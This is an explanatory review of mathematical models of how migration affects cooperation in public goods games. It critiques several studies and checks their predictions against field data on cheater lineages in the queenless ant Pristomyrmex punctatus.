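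Roy and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each patch as if it exchanged migrants with an average of the whole network. A patch with few links then has only one stable state, in which defectors dominate. With more links, a second stable state with many cooperators appears, and over some range of link numbers, a patch can settle into either one. Small initial differences determine which, so even some patches with many links end up with a majority of defectors. The correlation between a patch's number of links and whether cooperators dominate it is only about 0.17.

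This approximation fits the simulated patches well, but it uses average densities taken from the simulation. It explains which patches are likely to have many cooperators but not why the average density rises, a question Roy and colleagues leave open.

Patterns can form without hubs. Cooperators also became more common in networks where patches had similar numbers of links, though the number of links then had less effect on where cooperators lived. The advantage of hubs may depend on the rule that individuals leave a patch at a higher rate when it has more links. If they left every patch at the same rate and hubs only offered more destinations, surplus defectors would not leave hubs any faster.

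### When speed depends on local conditions

In *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics*, Park and Gokhale (2019) kept the cooperators' speed constant but let the defectors' speed vary with the local density and the local share of cooperators. Defectors still had no preferred direction, unlike individuals that move towards cooperators or away from defectors.

They compared 16 such rules at $\alpha = 2.32$, where a well-mixed population dies out. If defectors slowed down in sparse areas, the population generally formed dots or chaotic patterns, which tend to occur close to the conditions for extinction. Other rules mostly produced stripes, which occur farther from those conditions.

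Park and Gokhale then examined two rules in more detail. In one, based loosely on bacterial growth, defectors move fastest at intermediate densities and in even mixtures. In the other, based on the idea that people avoid both empty and overcrowded places, they move fastest at very low and very high densities. With $\rho = u+v$ for the total density and $x$ for the share of cooperators, the ratios of movement rates are

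$$\kappa_{\text{bacterial}} = 1+16\,\sigma\,\rho(1-\rho)\,x(1-x), \qquad \kappa_{\text{human}} = 1+\sigma\,(1-2\rho)^2$$

where $\sigma$ sets how strongly speed responds to local conditions.

The two rules differ most in sparse populations. If individuals occupy 5% of places, half of them are cooperators, and $\sigma$ is 20, defectors move about 5 times as fast as cooperators under the bacterial rule but 17 times as fast under the human one. Below the threshold multiplier, populations survived over a wider range of conditions with the human rule. Under the bacterial rule, defectors lose much of their extra speed when the population is close to extinction, so they leave the remaining clusters of cooperators more slowly.

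Above the threshold, where a mixture can survive without patterns, the bacterial rule produced patterns over a wider range than the human rule. The population is denser there, so defectors move faster under the bacterial rule and more slowly under the human one. An average ratio of movement rates measured across a whole habitat could therefore be misleading, because survival depends on how fast defectors move when the population is sparse.

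## Does it matter whether migrants choose where to go?

In the models so far, migrants moved in random directions, even where their speed depended on local conditions. Many organisms choose their direction. Bacteria swim towards food and away from poisons, and people leave poor regions for richer ones. When individuals choose, the outcome depends on where each type goes as well as how fast it moves. A cooperator that moves away from defectors may also leave behind the other cooperators it depends on.

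### Moving to where growth is faster

Young and Belmonte (2018), in *Fast cheater migration stabilizes coexistence in a public goods dilemma on networks*, let individuals move only to patches where their own type grows faster. In a patch with $u$ cooperators and $v$ defectors, measured in arbitrary units, the growth rates per individual are

$$F = \frac{5u}{u+v} - 3 - (u+v), \qquad G = \frac{6u}{u+v} - 3.7 - (u+v)$$

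for cooperators and defectors respectively. The fraction $u/(u+v)$ is the amount of shared good per head, which defectors convert into offspring more efficiently. Cooperators die at a rate of 2 and pay 1 for contributing, which makes 3, while defectors die at a rate of 3.7. The last term is crowding.

With two patches, the numbers in patch 1 change as

$$\dot u_1 = u_1F_1 + \beta_C\,(F_1-F_2)\,u_{\text{low}}, \qquad \dot v_1 = v_1G_1 + \beta_D\,(G_1-G_2)\,v_{\text{low}}$$

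where $u_{\text{low}}$ is the number of cooperators in the patch where cooperators grow more slowly, and $v_{\text{low}}$ is the same for defectors. Patch 2 has the same movement terms with the opposite sign. The constants $\beta_C$ and $\beta_D$ are mobilities, which differ from the migration rates used earlier because nobody moves unless the patches differ. If defectors have a mobility of 0.2 and grow faster in the other patch by 0.5, then 10% of them leave per unit of time.

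An isolated patch does not collapse in this model. Subtracting the growth rates gives $G - F = x - 0.7$, where $x$ is the fraction of cooperators, so defectors gain ground only when cooperators make up more than 70% of the patch. The two types settle at 0.35 cooperators and 0.15 defectors. Cooperators alone would reach 2, so defectors reduce the total population by 75% and the number of cooperators by 82.5%. This is a severe partial loss, but it is stable. (Extinction is stable too, and a patch with too few cooperators for its defectors dies out.)

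Migration therefore has no collapse to prevent here, but it can cause one. An excess of cooperators in one patch raises the growth rate of cooperators there, which attracts more of them. An excess of defectors lowers the growth rate of defectors, which makes them leave. Because individuals move in response to the same differences in growth that drive births and deaths, migration amplifies both effects. Two equal patches remain stable if

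$$0.70\,(1+2\beta_C) < 1.41\,(1+2\beta_D)$$

The number 0.70 measures how strongly an excess of cooperators reinforces itself through births and deaths, and 1.41 measures how strongly an excess of defectors corrects itself. With a defector mobility of 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.97, and the patches become unstable when the cooperators' mobility exceeds about 0.91.

Young and Belmonte simulated cooperator mobilities around this value. They started both patches with 2 units of cooperators and added 0.1 units of defectors to the first. At a mobility of 0.5, both patches settled at the usual mixture. At 0.95, both survived, but one population rose as the other fell, as individuals moved back and forth. At 1.1, the swings grew until the first patch died out, and at 1.2 the second died out. Small changes in mobility or starting numbers can change which patch survives, so the survivor is practically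 unpredictable unless one patch is much better than the other. When one patch could hold ten times as many individuals as the other, it nearly always survived.

In a network of $N$ patches that all exchange migrants, the 2 in each bracket becomes $N$, and the condition for stability is roughly

$$\beta_C < 2.01\,\beta_D + \frac{1.01}{N}$$

Larger networks tolerate less movement by cooperators:

| Number of patches | Highest stable mobility of cooperators, when $\beta_D = 0.2$ |
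|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 |

A network of any size is therefore stable if cooperators are less than about twice as mobile as defectors. Above its limit on cooperator mobility, a network loses patches one at a time until it is small enough to be stable. In a simulation of four patches, one had died out at a cooperator mobility of 0.7, two at 0.8 and three at 1.0. The network has 82.5% fewer cooperators than four patches without defectors would have when all four patches survive, and about 96% fewer when only one does.

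Losing patches can also break up a network. When a single link joined two groups of four patches, one of the two patches it connected collapsed first, which cut the groups off from each other. Collapses also turned rings into lines and broke lines into shorter pieces.

Young and Belmonte conclude that colonies would face collapse if cooperators migrated about as fast as defectors. Their own condition does not support this, at least for small disturbances. When the two types are equally mobile, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so patches that are stable in isolation remain stable however fast everyone moves. Migration can do damage only if cooperators are more mobile than defectors.

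Dead patches stay empty partly because of the movement rule. The full equations include a small constant that leaves an empty patch without any shared good. A cooperator there would have a growth rate of −3, so no individual that follows growth rates would move there. In preliminary simulations, Young and Belmonte found that some random migration by cooperators could keep patches from collapsing, while random migration by defectors made no difference. This is probably because cooperators moving at random also enter nearly empty patches, where very few of them are needed to start a population.

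### Is this a fair model of ants?

Bairagya and Chakraborty object that Young and Belmonte build coexistence into their model. Both pairs of researchers have in mind ants whose colonies' survival is thought to need explaining, and a model in which an isolated colony survives anyway cannot explain it.

With the other parameters unchanged, the coexistence also requires the defectors' death rate to stay within a narrow range, between 3.6 and 4. Below 3.6, defectors become so common that the patch dies out, and above 4, cooperators displace them.

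Bairagya and Chakraborty also criticise the model for giving cooperators a higher death rate than defectors, when observations of the ants point to better survival among defectors. In fact, the model gives defectors the higher death rate. Young and Belmonte's parameter table lists 2 for cooperators and 3.7 for defectors, and defectors still die faster after we add the cooperators' cost of 1. This makes the objection stronger. If defectors really survive better, the observations contradict the assumption that keeps the model's patches alive. With equal death rates, defectors would outgrow cooperators in every mixture.

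Within a patch, the extra deaths of defectors have the same effect as the excess migration loss $\nu$, which also lets cooperators coexist with defectors in a game they would otherwise lose. But we can't reinterpret these deaths as deaths during migration, because they would then rise and fall with the defectors' mobility, and in this model they are fixed.

Their remaining objection is that an ant would need to know how well its type is doing in other colonies to choose between them. This is a good argument against using the model to describe ants, but it is weaker for bacteria, which can detect changes in the concentration of a substance as they swim and need no information about distant places.

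### Four ways to choose a direction

Funk and Hauert studied movement that relies only on such local information. They used the ecological public goods game, in which groups shrink when the population is sparse, and added four kinds of directed movement to random movement in continuous space:

| Who moves | Direction | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating cooperators | Towards cooperators | Helps |
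| Spreading defectors | Away from defectors | Helps |
| Hunting defectors | Towards cooperators | Hurts |
| Fleeing cooperators | Away from defectors | Hurts |

Here, helping means making it easier for clusters of cooperators to form. Whenever patterns formed in the simulations, average density and the cooperators' share of the population were both higher than in a well-mixed population.

Funk and Hauert derive a condition that must hold for patterns to grow out of a uniform mixture. Let $D_C$ and $D_D$ be the coefficients of random movement, $A_C$ and $A_D$ the strengths with which cooperators and defectors move towards cooperators, and $R_C$ and $R_D$ the strengths with which they move away from defectors. With $w$ for the share of empty places and the same effects $a$ of extra individuals as in the previous section, the condition is

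$$a_{CC}\,(D_D + R_D vw) > |a_{DD}|\,(D_C - A_C uw) + a_{DC}R_C uw + |a_{CD}|A_D vw$$

Near the uniform mixture, avoidance among defectors has the same effect as faster random movement, because $R_D vw$ adds to $D_D$. Aggregation by cooperators acts like slower random movement. Both widen the gap in speed between defectors and cooperators that produces a Turing instability.

In the earlier example with a multiplier of 2.5, defectors had to move 9.2 times as fast as cooperators for patterns to form. If both types have a random movement coefficient of 0.1, defectors can produce patterns by avoiding each other with a strength of about 9. Hunting and fleeing make it harder for patterns to form. If defectors hunt with a strength of 4, the required ratio of random speeds rises from 9.2 to about 18, and if cooperators flee with a strength of 4, it rises to about 17.

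Fleeing from defectors fails to protect cooperators because defectors depend on the shared good and are therefore most common where cooperators are. A cooperator that moves away from high densities of defectors usually moves out of a cluster, towards its edge or into empty space, where it has few partners. The cluster then produces less of the good, and defectors follow the emigrants anyway. Cooperators can become so sparse that births no longer keep up with deaths.

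A cooperator that seeks other cooperators would move towards the centre of a cluster, even though it would meet more defectors there. Defectors that seek cooperators also converge on the clusters, while defectors that avoid each other leave them and so exploit the cooperators inside somewhat less.

Well-mixed populations die out when the multiplier is below about 2.37, and in that range these differences can determine whether a population survives. At a multiplier of 2.325 and equal random speeds, defectors that avoided each other with a strength of 8 produced nearly stationary clusters. Aggregation and spreading could also rescue populations in which cooperators moved faster than defectors, which random movement alone cannot do. Above the threshold, patterns tended to fade and populations mostly returned to the uniform mixture.

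When cooperators aggregate, a denser cluster attracts more of them, which makes it denser still. In the example with a multiplier of 2.5 and equal random speeds, patterns require an aggregation strength of at least about 1.4, but above about 1.6 the attraction outweighs random movement and the equations no longer give a smooth pattern. Funk and Hauert saw cooperators crowd out defectors completely in such cases. However, the clusters had abrupt edges whose shape depended on the computer's grid, so this is weak evidence that aggregation could eliminate defectors in a real population. Strong aggregation also kept cooperators from colonising empty space.

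### Following growth rates combines all four

Young and Belmonte's rule combines these movements. At the coexistence point, each additional unit of cooperators in a patch raises the growth rate of cooperators by 2, and each additional unit of defectors lowers it by 8. Cooperators that follow their growth rate therefore aggregate, but they flee defectors four times as strongly. The growth rate of defectors rises by 2.6 with each unit of cooperators and falls by 9.4 with each unit of defectors, so defectors hunt cooperators but avoid each other more strongly.

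This helps explain why the two models give different results when the uniform mixture becomes unstable. In Funk and Hauert's model, cooperators can settle into lasting clusters. In Young and Belmonte's model, the patches oscillate and then die out, because cooperators gather in one patch, defectors follow, and the cooperators leave again.

We can check this by removing fleeing and hunting from Young and Belmonte's rule, so that cooperators respond only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors. A difference between two patches then grows steadily, without oscillating, as soon as

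$$(1+2\beta_C)(1+2\beta_D) > 1.11$$

If cooperators don't move, a defector mobility of about 0.05 is enough. With the complete rule, raising defector mobility only makes equal patches more stable. Raising cooperator mobility can make them unstable, but at first the differences between patches oscillate as they grow, because of the chase. Small differences grow without oscillating only when cooperators are far more mobile than defectors. For example, if defector mobility is 0.2, cooperator mobility must exceed about 2.2.

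### Moving towards the shared good

Organisms may also respond to the good itself without detecting who produced it. Zhao and colleagues kept Young and Belmonte's rules for births and deaths but let the good spread through continuous space. Individuals move partly at random and partly towards higher concentrations of the good.

When migrants move only at random, patterns form through the familiar mechanism, in which defectors diffuse faster than cooperators and the good. When cooperators and the good both had a diffusion coefficient of 0.01, patterns formed once the defectors' coefficient exceeded 0.0486, nearly five times as high.

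Directed movement can produce patterns even if everything spreads randomly at the same rate. With all three coefficients at 0.03 and a sensitivity of 1 for defectors, the sensitivity of cooperators had to exceed 6.46 for patterns to form. Suppose the concentration of the good, which is 0.7 in the uniform mixture, is 0.1 higher at one neighbouring spot than at another. A cooperator at the threshold sensitivity is then about 1.9 times as likely to choose the richer spot as the poorer one, and a defector about 1.1 times. Each additional unit of sensitivity in defectors raises the threshold for cooperators by about one unit, because defectors that are better at finding the good use it up where it accumulates.

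Zhao and colleagues found that, over a wide range of conditions, the patterns created by fast random movement of defectors tended to increase the average levels of both cooperation and the shared good across the habitat, while those created by cooperators moving towards the good tended to reduce both.

Cooperators may do worse by moving toward the public good, probably because strong directed movement turns their clusters from sources into sinks. In a stationary pattern, births and deaths must balance migration at every point. Random movement carries cooperators out of a cluster, so births there must exceed deaths for the pattern to last. Strong directed movement carries them in, so deaths must exceed births. The clusters are then overcrowded, and cooperators keep leaving places that have less of the good but more room.

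The size of these effects can be approximated when patterns are weak. If the density of cooperators varies by 10% above and below its average, a pattern caused by fast defectors raises the average number of cooperators by about 0.24% compared with the uniform mixture, at the thresholds above. A pattern caused by cooperators moving towards the good lowers it by about 0.18%. Both effects grow with the square of the variation, so they quadruple when the density varies by 20%. The approximation fails for strong patterns, where the effects could be much larger.

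Aggregation helps in Funk and Hauert's model because it slows the net loss of cooperators from clusters. In their smooth patterns, random movement still outweighs the attraction between cooperators, so more cooperators leave a cluster than enter it and the cluster remains a source.

Moving away from something harmful can have a similar effect to moving towards something good. *The Role of Space, Density and Migration in Social Dilemmas* (Bara, Santos and Turrini, 2023) simulates a city in which defectors pollute their surroundings and cooperators clean theirs. Everyone moves to the least polluted empty site within reach. A lone cooperator stays where it is because its own site is the cleanest around. A lone defector that can see beyond its immediate neighbours never settles, because it pollutes wherever it goes and can always find a cleaner site. The same rule makes defectors move more than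 cooperators and drives defectors away from each other.

Defectors also seek out cooperators, as hunting defectors do, and their pollution drives the cooperators away. Bara and colleagues nevertheless found that displaced cooperators eventually formed clusters, which reduced the average resident's exposure to pollution. Migration also stabilised cooperation in dense cities. Unlike fleeing cooperators in Funk and Hauert's model, cooperators here respond to the pollution left after cleaning, so a group of cooperators is attractive in itself.

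### Leaving after repeated exploitation

Cooperators may be able to decide when to leave even if they cannot compare places. In *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), cooperators leave a patch after defectors have exploited them $m$ times in a row. If defectors make up a fraction $y$ of the patch, cooperators leave at a rate proportional to $y^m$. Defectors leave at a constant rate. Both types move to a neighbouring patch without choosing which one, and every migrant survives.

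The game is a snowdrift game, in which a player does better by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating with a defector. In the main example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0.2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperators and defectors coexist in an isolated patch, with about 47% cooperators.

Avoiding defectors changes the outcome only when the patches are linked strongly enough. With two patches and $m = 3$, both settled at the same mixture as an isolated patch until the link strength, which multiplies all leaving rates, exceeded 7.56. Above that, cooperators formed a majority in one patch and largely abandoned the other. At the threshold, a defector moves about three times in an average life, and about 70% of cooperators never move.

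Since movement between identical patches cancels out, avoidance can help only if it makes a small difference between them grow. An extra cooperator in a patch has two effects on emigration. It is one more individual that might leave, but it also lowers the fraction of defectors, which makes all the other cooperators less likely to leave. With $x$ for the fraction of cooperators, the second effect is larger if

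$$m\,x > 1$$

At 47% cooperators, $m$ must be at least 3. Cooperators that leave after a single bad encounter never meet this condition, because $x$ is always below 1. They leave good patches almost as readily as bad ones, so the patches stay alike.

Fahimipour and colleagues tested 20 million combinations of payoffs and other parameters and found that more forgiving cooperators generally needed weaker links between patches to form havens. But there is a limit to how much forgiveness helps. Solving their equations for the payoffs in the example gives the following thresholds for two patches:

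| Exploited how many times in a row before leaving | Link strength needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No strength is enough |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 76 |

Cooperators that tolerate ten defections in a row hardly ever leave, so they can't gather in the better patch unless the link is extremely strong.

In larger networks, the threshold depends on the links. In the example, a patch with 15 links of strength 1 is enough to make the uniform state unstable. Fahimipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 100 patches each and found that defectors dominated the most isolated patches. Cooperators did best in well-connected patches, but the most central patches had nearly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Many patches had few cooperators even in networks with havens.

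Avoiding defectors works in Fahimipour's model but fleeing them fails in Funk and Hauert's because the cooperators respond to different things. In Funk and Hauert's model, fleeing cooperators respond to the *density* of defectors, which is highest in the clusters. In Fahimipour's, they respond to the *fraction* of defectors, which falls as cooperators gather. They therefore aggregate, since they stay in a cooperative patch even if it contains many defectors and leave one where cooperators are scarce.

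Fahimipour and colleagues prove that this instability can't occur in the prisoner's dilemma, because the game has no stable mixture of cooperators and defectors from which it could start. Avoidance can increase the share of cooperators where they already persist, but the proof gives no reason to expect avoidance to save them in a patch where defectors always earn more. The proof doesn't rule out lasting differences between patches that start out very unequal.

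### When leaving early is better

A model with almost the same rule for leaving favours the opposite temperament. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (Kroumi, 2025) divides a population into many islands, each with a fixed number of individuals. At each step, one individual has an offspring, which replaces a random individual on its own island or, if it migrates, on another. Payoffs from the game only slightly affect who reproduces.

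All offspring migrate at a low basic rate. Those of cooperators have an additional probability of migrating that is proportional to $a\,y^{\gamma}$, where $y$ is again the fraction of defectors, $a$ is the strength of the response and $\gamma$ is the tolerance for defectors. Kroumi asks how this affects the chance that the descendants of a single cooperator eventually take over. When basic migration is rare, the additional migration changes that chance in proportion to

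$$a\,\frac{2-\gamma}{6\gamma(\gamma+1)}$$

This is positive if $\gamma$ is below 2 and negative if it is above 2. Cooperators benefit if they leave when only a few defectors are present, and suffer if they wait until defectors are common. In the group game from the first section, where defectors have an advantage of 1/24, cooperators with $\gamma = 1$ do better than a type with no advantage or disadvantage if $a$ is above 1/4. The effect disappears when basic migration is frequent, because the islands are then practically one population.

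The expression above contains no payoffs, so the benefit would be just as large if there were no shared good to exploit. This suggests a different cause from the one Kroumi gives, which is that migrants escape exploitation and cooperators can then cluster together.

Migration helps cooperators when it makes their offspring more likely to replace defectors. Suppose 80% of an island's residents are cooperators, compared with 30% of the whole population. A cooperator's offspring that stays has an 80% chance of replacing another cooperator, which does not increase the number of cooperators. If it leaves, that chance is only 30%. On an island with 10% cooperators, the offspring does better to stay, because it is more likely to replace a defector there than elsewhere. Cooperators thus gain by leaving islands where they are common. Sensitive cooperators do this because they leave even when there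 are only a few defectors, whereas tolerant ones leave mainly islands with many defectors, where they would do better to stay.

Fahimipour's patches have no fixed size. Cooperators can increase in a good patch without each newcomer replacing a resident, and their presence raises the birth rate, so they benefit from staying together. On Kroumi's islands, a group of cooperators can't outgrow the number of places on the island, and its members mostly compete with each other. How tolerant cooperators should be therefore depends on whether a cooperative patch can support more individuals than a patch of defectors.

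On Kroumi's islands, defectors would gain the same advantage if they had the higher migration rate, because their offspring would also replace fewer of their own type.

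## What do ant colonies and yeast cultures show?

Bairagya and Chakraborty built their model around the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* (*P. pungens* in older works), which lives in Japan. Its colonies can contain both workers, which cooperate, and cheaters, which defect and migrate more. But at the ants' reported migration rates, every colony in the model dies out, even if residents kill every migrant. Either some of the numbers are wrong or something else keeps the ants alive.

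### Workers and cheaters

The species has no queens. Young workers stay in the nest, lay eggs and look after the brood. Older ones become sterile and go out to find food. The eggs develop without fertilisation, so a daughter is a genetic copy of her mother. Sanada-Morimura, Minai and colleagues (2003), in *Encounter-induced hostility to neighbors in the ant Pristomyrmex pungens*, report colonies of thousands to hundreds of thousands of ants. A colony nests under fallen leaves or in rotting logs and moves about every two weeks in the warm season.

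Some colonies also contain larger ants that lay more eggs and do almost no other work. Some worker lines can probably also produce large ants when food is plentiful, so not every large ant belongs to a line of cheaters. But one genetic line has produced only large ants over several generations. Its members correspond to the defectors in the model, and the shared good is the work that keeps the colony's brood alive.

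*Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013) compared the two types in the laboratory. Cheaters survived better and reproduced more than the workers they lived with, but groups of cheaters alone failed to raise offspring. Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013) describes this as the first public goods dilemma found outside humans and microorganisms. In the field, too, workers reproduce less in colonies with a larger proportion of large ants.

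The experiments therefore support the order of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A cheater does better than a worker in the same colony, and a colony of cheaters does worse than a colony of workers. The model's predictions also depend on the size of the cheaters' advantage, which is harder to determine.

The cheaters are also an old lineage. Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, estimated the lineage's age from genetic differences among ants from a field population. All the cheaters descended from one ancestor, and the lineage had lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations. The ants reproduce once in their lives, in summer, so a generation takes about a year.

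Even 200 generations is far longer than one colony could support cheaters in the model. With the ant payoffs, the descendants of a single cheater in a colony of 10,000 make up 4% of the ants after about 12 generations and half after about 20. To last for centuries, the cheater lineage has to keep reaching new colonies, and Dobata and colleagues found genetic evidence that it does.

### The reported migration rates are too low

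Bairagya and Chakraborty assume migration rates on the order of 0.00001 per generation for workers and 0.01 for cheaters. They credit these figures to the 2013 laboratory study, although it was the 2011 field study that examined movement between wild colonies. A generation is roughly one unit of time in the model, since a payoff of 1 represents about one offspring per ant.

The excess migration loss is therefore

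$$\nu = h\,(0.01 - 0.00001) = 0.00999\,h$$

If every migrant dies, $\nu$ is 0.00999. This is just below $|S| = 0.01$, the lowest advantage cheaters have with the ant payoffs, and about a quarter of their 0.042 advantage in the group game. Colonies with the same numbers of workers and cheaters die out in both games.

Little can be concluded from how close the first comparison is. Bairagya and Chakraborty reason that a worker surrounded by cheaters raises no brood but still expends effort, so $S$ must be negative. They then set it to −0.01 without citing any measurement of that loss. They also chose $T = 1.5$, based only on cheaters doing better than workers when surrounded by workers. They expect the same qualitative results from any payoffs ranked in the same order, but whether workers survive at a given migration rate depends on the actual values.

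If every migrant dies, equal colonies can survive in theory when $|S|$ is much smaller, below about 0.0067. But even with $S = 0$, each would have only about 200 ants, four of them workers. $T$ matters far more, because it determines how fast cheaters multiply in a colony that still has plenty of workers.

Unequal colonies don't rescue the workers either, for much the same reason that equal migration rates don't. Immigrants can only worsen the mix in the colony with the most workers per cheater, so the most that migration can do for that colony is remove its cheaters at a rate of 0.01 while removing hardly any workers. Its workers can hold their share only if

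$$f_D - f_C \le \mu_D - \mu_C$$

The right-hand side is 0.00999, which is below the cheaters' smallest advantage in either game, so even the best colony gets worse in every mixture. It doesn't matter how many migrants die, how many colonies there are or how they start out.

Bairagya and Chakraborty are more hopeful. They write that hostility lets unequal colonies survive when cheaters migrate at a rate below 0.01, and that this may explain the survival of the ants. With their own value of $S$, however, the condition above rules this out. They also write that, in the group game, colonies of workers alone can be stable at the rates observed in the ants. That requires cheaters to leave at a rate above 0.042, which is "of the order of" 0.01 only if the phrase is read loosely.

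### How many intruders get in?

If the true rate for cheaters is higher than 0.01, the outcome depends on how many migrants die. *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes experiments in which researchers collected colonies in Mie Prefecture and placed single marked ants in the nests of other colonies. They filmed the first few minutes, then checked after one hour and 24 hours whether the intruder was alive and inside the nest. Only 6.7% of cheaters got in, and host workers attacked and eliminated most of the others.

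Unlike many parasites of other species, the cheaters had no special way of getting past the hosts, and they met the aggression that these ants usually show to strangers. This gives some support to the assumption that $h$ is the same for workers and cheaters.

If we count every failure as a death, $h$ is about 0.93. The figure in the wild could be lower, because a rejected ant might escape and try another colony or go home. It could also be higher, because a migrant has to find a colony first, whereas the experimenters put the cheaters straight into one.

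With $h = 0.933$ and workers leaving at a rate of 0.00001, equal colonies would settle as follows:

| Rate at which cheaters leave | Ant payoffs | Group game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | extinct | extinct |
| 0.03 | 10 workers among 270 ants | extinct |
| 0.05 | 50 workers among 660 ants | 10,000 workers, no cheaters |
| 0.15 | 680 workers among 2,600 ants | 10,000 workers, no cheaters |
| 0.5 | 8,700 workers among 9,300 ants | 10,000 workers, no cheaters |

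If the migration rate were off by a factor of three, cooperation among the ants would still fail in both games. If it were off by a factor of five, cooperation would succeed completely in the group game, but the game with ant payoffs would still produce far too few workers for a real colony.

An error of that size is possible because there are two ways to count migrants. In the model, $\mu_D$ is the rate at which cheaters leave, including those that die. Genetic data mostly reveal migrants that settled and had offspring. If 1% of cheaters per generation successfully move to another colony, and only 6.7% of attempts succeed, then about 15% must leave, as in the fourth row of the table. Whether the ants' migration rates can save the workers may therefore depend on whether the figure of 0.01 describes departures or arrivals.

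### What real colonies look like

The share of cheaters in real colonies gives another check on the model. Satow, Satoh and Hirota (2013), in *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*, cite an earlier genetic survey in which cheaters made up less than 4% of the ants in a colony. Bairagya and Chakraborty cite a 1984 study for shares of up to almost 50%. That study predates the discovery of the cheater line, so it probably counted large ants of any descent.

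Suppose cheaters remain 4% of a colony. With a difference of 0.00999 between the migration rates, the condition above then requires $T$ to be no more than about 1.01, so a cheater surrounded by workers could do only about 1% better than they do. That seems a very small advantage for an ant that lays more eggs, lives longer and avoids the work outside. If $T$ is 1.5, about half of all cheaters would have to leave in each generation.

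But a colony with 4% cheaters may not be stable. It could be in the early stages of a decline that takes decades, which a biologist visiting for a few summers might not notice. If so, the surveys show cheaters passing from colony to colony, much as an infection passes from host to host.

The rarity of cheaters fits this picture better than it fits the model's surviving states, in which either every colony has cheaters or none does. Satow and colleagues report collecting more than 200 colonies from several dozen populations over five years and finding cheaters in only three. But in the population that Dobata's group studied, many colonies had them.

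We can roughly estimate how fast such an infection should spread from the ant payoffs, a departure rate of 0.01 and the 6.7% success rate. By the time half of a colony's ants are cheaters, about 160 cheaters will have left, and about 11 of those will have got into another colony. A cheater among workers has 1.5 offspring for every death, so about two thirds of the new lines would soon die out by chance. That leaves three or four newly infected colonies for each old one, enough for cheaters to spread quickly wherever they can reach other colonies.

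Cheaters probably can't reach most colonies. The ants have no wings, and Sanada-Morimura and colleagues report that a colony moves its nest no farther than 15 metres in a year. Dobata and colleagues found that colonies farther apart were also less closely related, as one would expect if the ants travel only short distances. They suggest that this restricted movement saves the species. Cheaters may destroy the colonies around them, but they rarely reach distant ones, and workers from those colonies can eventually resettle the empty ground.

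This explanation resembles the cycles of collapse and recolonisation in Waite's simulated microbes, except that in the models a few cooperators can refill an empty patch. According to Satow and colleagues, a small group of these ants lays too few eggs to found a colony (a worker lays about one egg a week), and new workers take a year to start laying. Empty ground therefore stays empty until a large colony splits or moves in, and the migration rate of individual workers has little to do with how fast colonies replace one another.

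The two explanations predict opposite effects if cheaters travelled more. In Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, more travel kills more cheaters and helps the workers. If Dobata and colleagues are right, more travel would carry cheaters to colonies that distance now protects. Both effects could operate at once, and nobody has moved cheaters between wild colonies to find out which is stronger.

### Attacking the neighbours

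Tsuji and Ito (1986), in *Territoriality in a Queenless Ant, Pristomyrmex pungens*, report that workers defend their nests, their trails and the aphids they feed from against other colonies. Unusually, these ants are more aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers, which Bairagya and Chakraborty call the nasty-neighbour effect. Many animals instead tolerate their neighbours and save their aggression for strangers, which biologists call the dear-enemy effect.

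Sanada-Morimura and colleagues collected ten colonies from one field in Tokyo, with nests between 8 and 94 metres apart. In each trial, they put two workers from different colonies in a small dish for five minutes and noted whether either bit the other. They ran five trials for each of 43 pairs of colonies, and the typical pair fought in two of the five. Colonies with closer nests fought more often, but the rank correlation was moderate (−0.445), so distance leaves much of the variation unexplained.

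They then showed that the ants learn this hostility. They took workers from colonies that were unlikely to have met. As a worker crossed a bridge to its food, they held a foreign ant against it, then separated the two before a fight could start. In one colony, after three days of such encounters, experienced workers fought members of the foreign colony in 80% of trials, compared with 10% for inexperienced nestmates. Across six colonies, experience increased hostility towards the familiar colony more than towards unfamiliar ones. In one colony that was followed for longer, the effect lasted at least 10 days after the last encounter but had disappeared by day 13.

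Inexperienced nestmates didn't become more hostile, so each ant seems to rely on its own memory. A cheater's chance of getting into a neighbouring nest may therefore depend on which workers it meets. But Sanada-Morimura and colleagues tested workers on neutral ground and counted bites, so we can't convert their scores into a value of $h$ for cheaters that enter a nest.

Bairagya and Chakraborty use a model of five colonies in a ring to test whether hostility towards neighbours helps the ants survive. Each colony receives 90% of its immigrants from the two colonies next to it and 10% from those farther away. In one version, residents kill 75% of migrants from neighbouring colonies and 50% of those from distant ones. In the other, the percentages are reversed. The researchers ran the model from ten random starting states at each of 2,304 combinations of migration rates, and found that colonies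 could survive at lower cheater migration rates when residents were harsher to neighbours.

This is because most migrants are neighbours. The average loss is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.725$ when residents mainly attack neighbours and $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.525$ when they mainly attack strangers. For equal colonies with the ant payoffs and almost stationary workers, this lowers the migration rate that cheaters need for the colonies to survive from about 0.028 to 0.020. Both rates are above the ants' reported rate of 0.01.

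Equal colonies would do just as well if residents killed 72.5% of all migrants, regardless of origin. So the benefit comes from killing more migrants, and the ring provides no evidence that neighbours are more dangerous than strangers. It does suggest that residents who can attack only some intruders should concentrate on the most common kind.

Bairagya and Chakraborty say that the model justifies the ants' behaviour in evolutionary terms. For that, more hostile ants would have to leave more descendants than less hostile ones, but the ring model compares sets of colonies in which every colony behaves the same way. A simpler explanation is that neighbours compete for the same food, and a colony that moves every two weeks has to learn quickly who its competitors are. Harvester ants and a species of termite also react more strongly to neighbours than to distant colonies, and the usual explanation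 is competition over food.

### When colonies merge

Ants that bite ants from other colonies in August may share a nest with them in winter. They spend the cold months in deep holes around trees, where space is scarce and other ant species often already live. Satow and colleagues suspected that colonies might merge then, which would explain why many contain several unrelated lines of workers.

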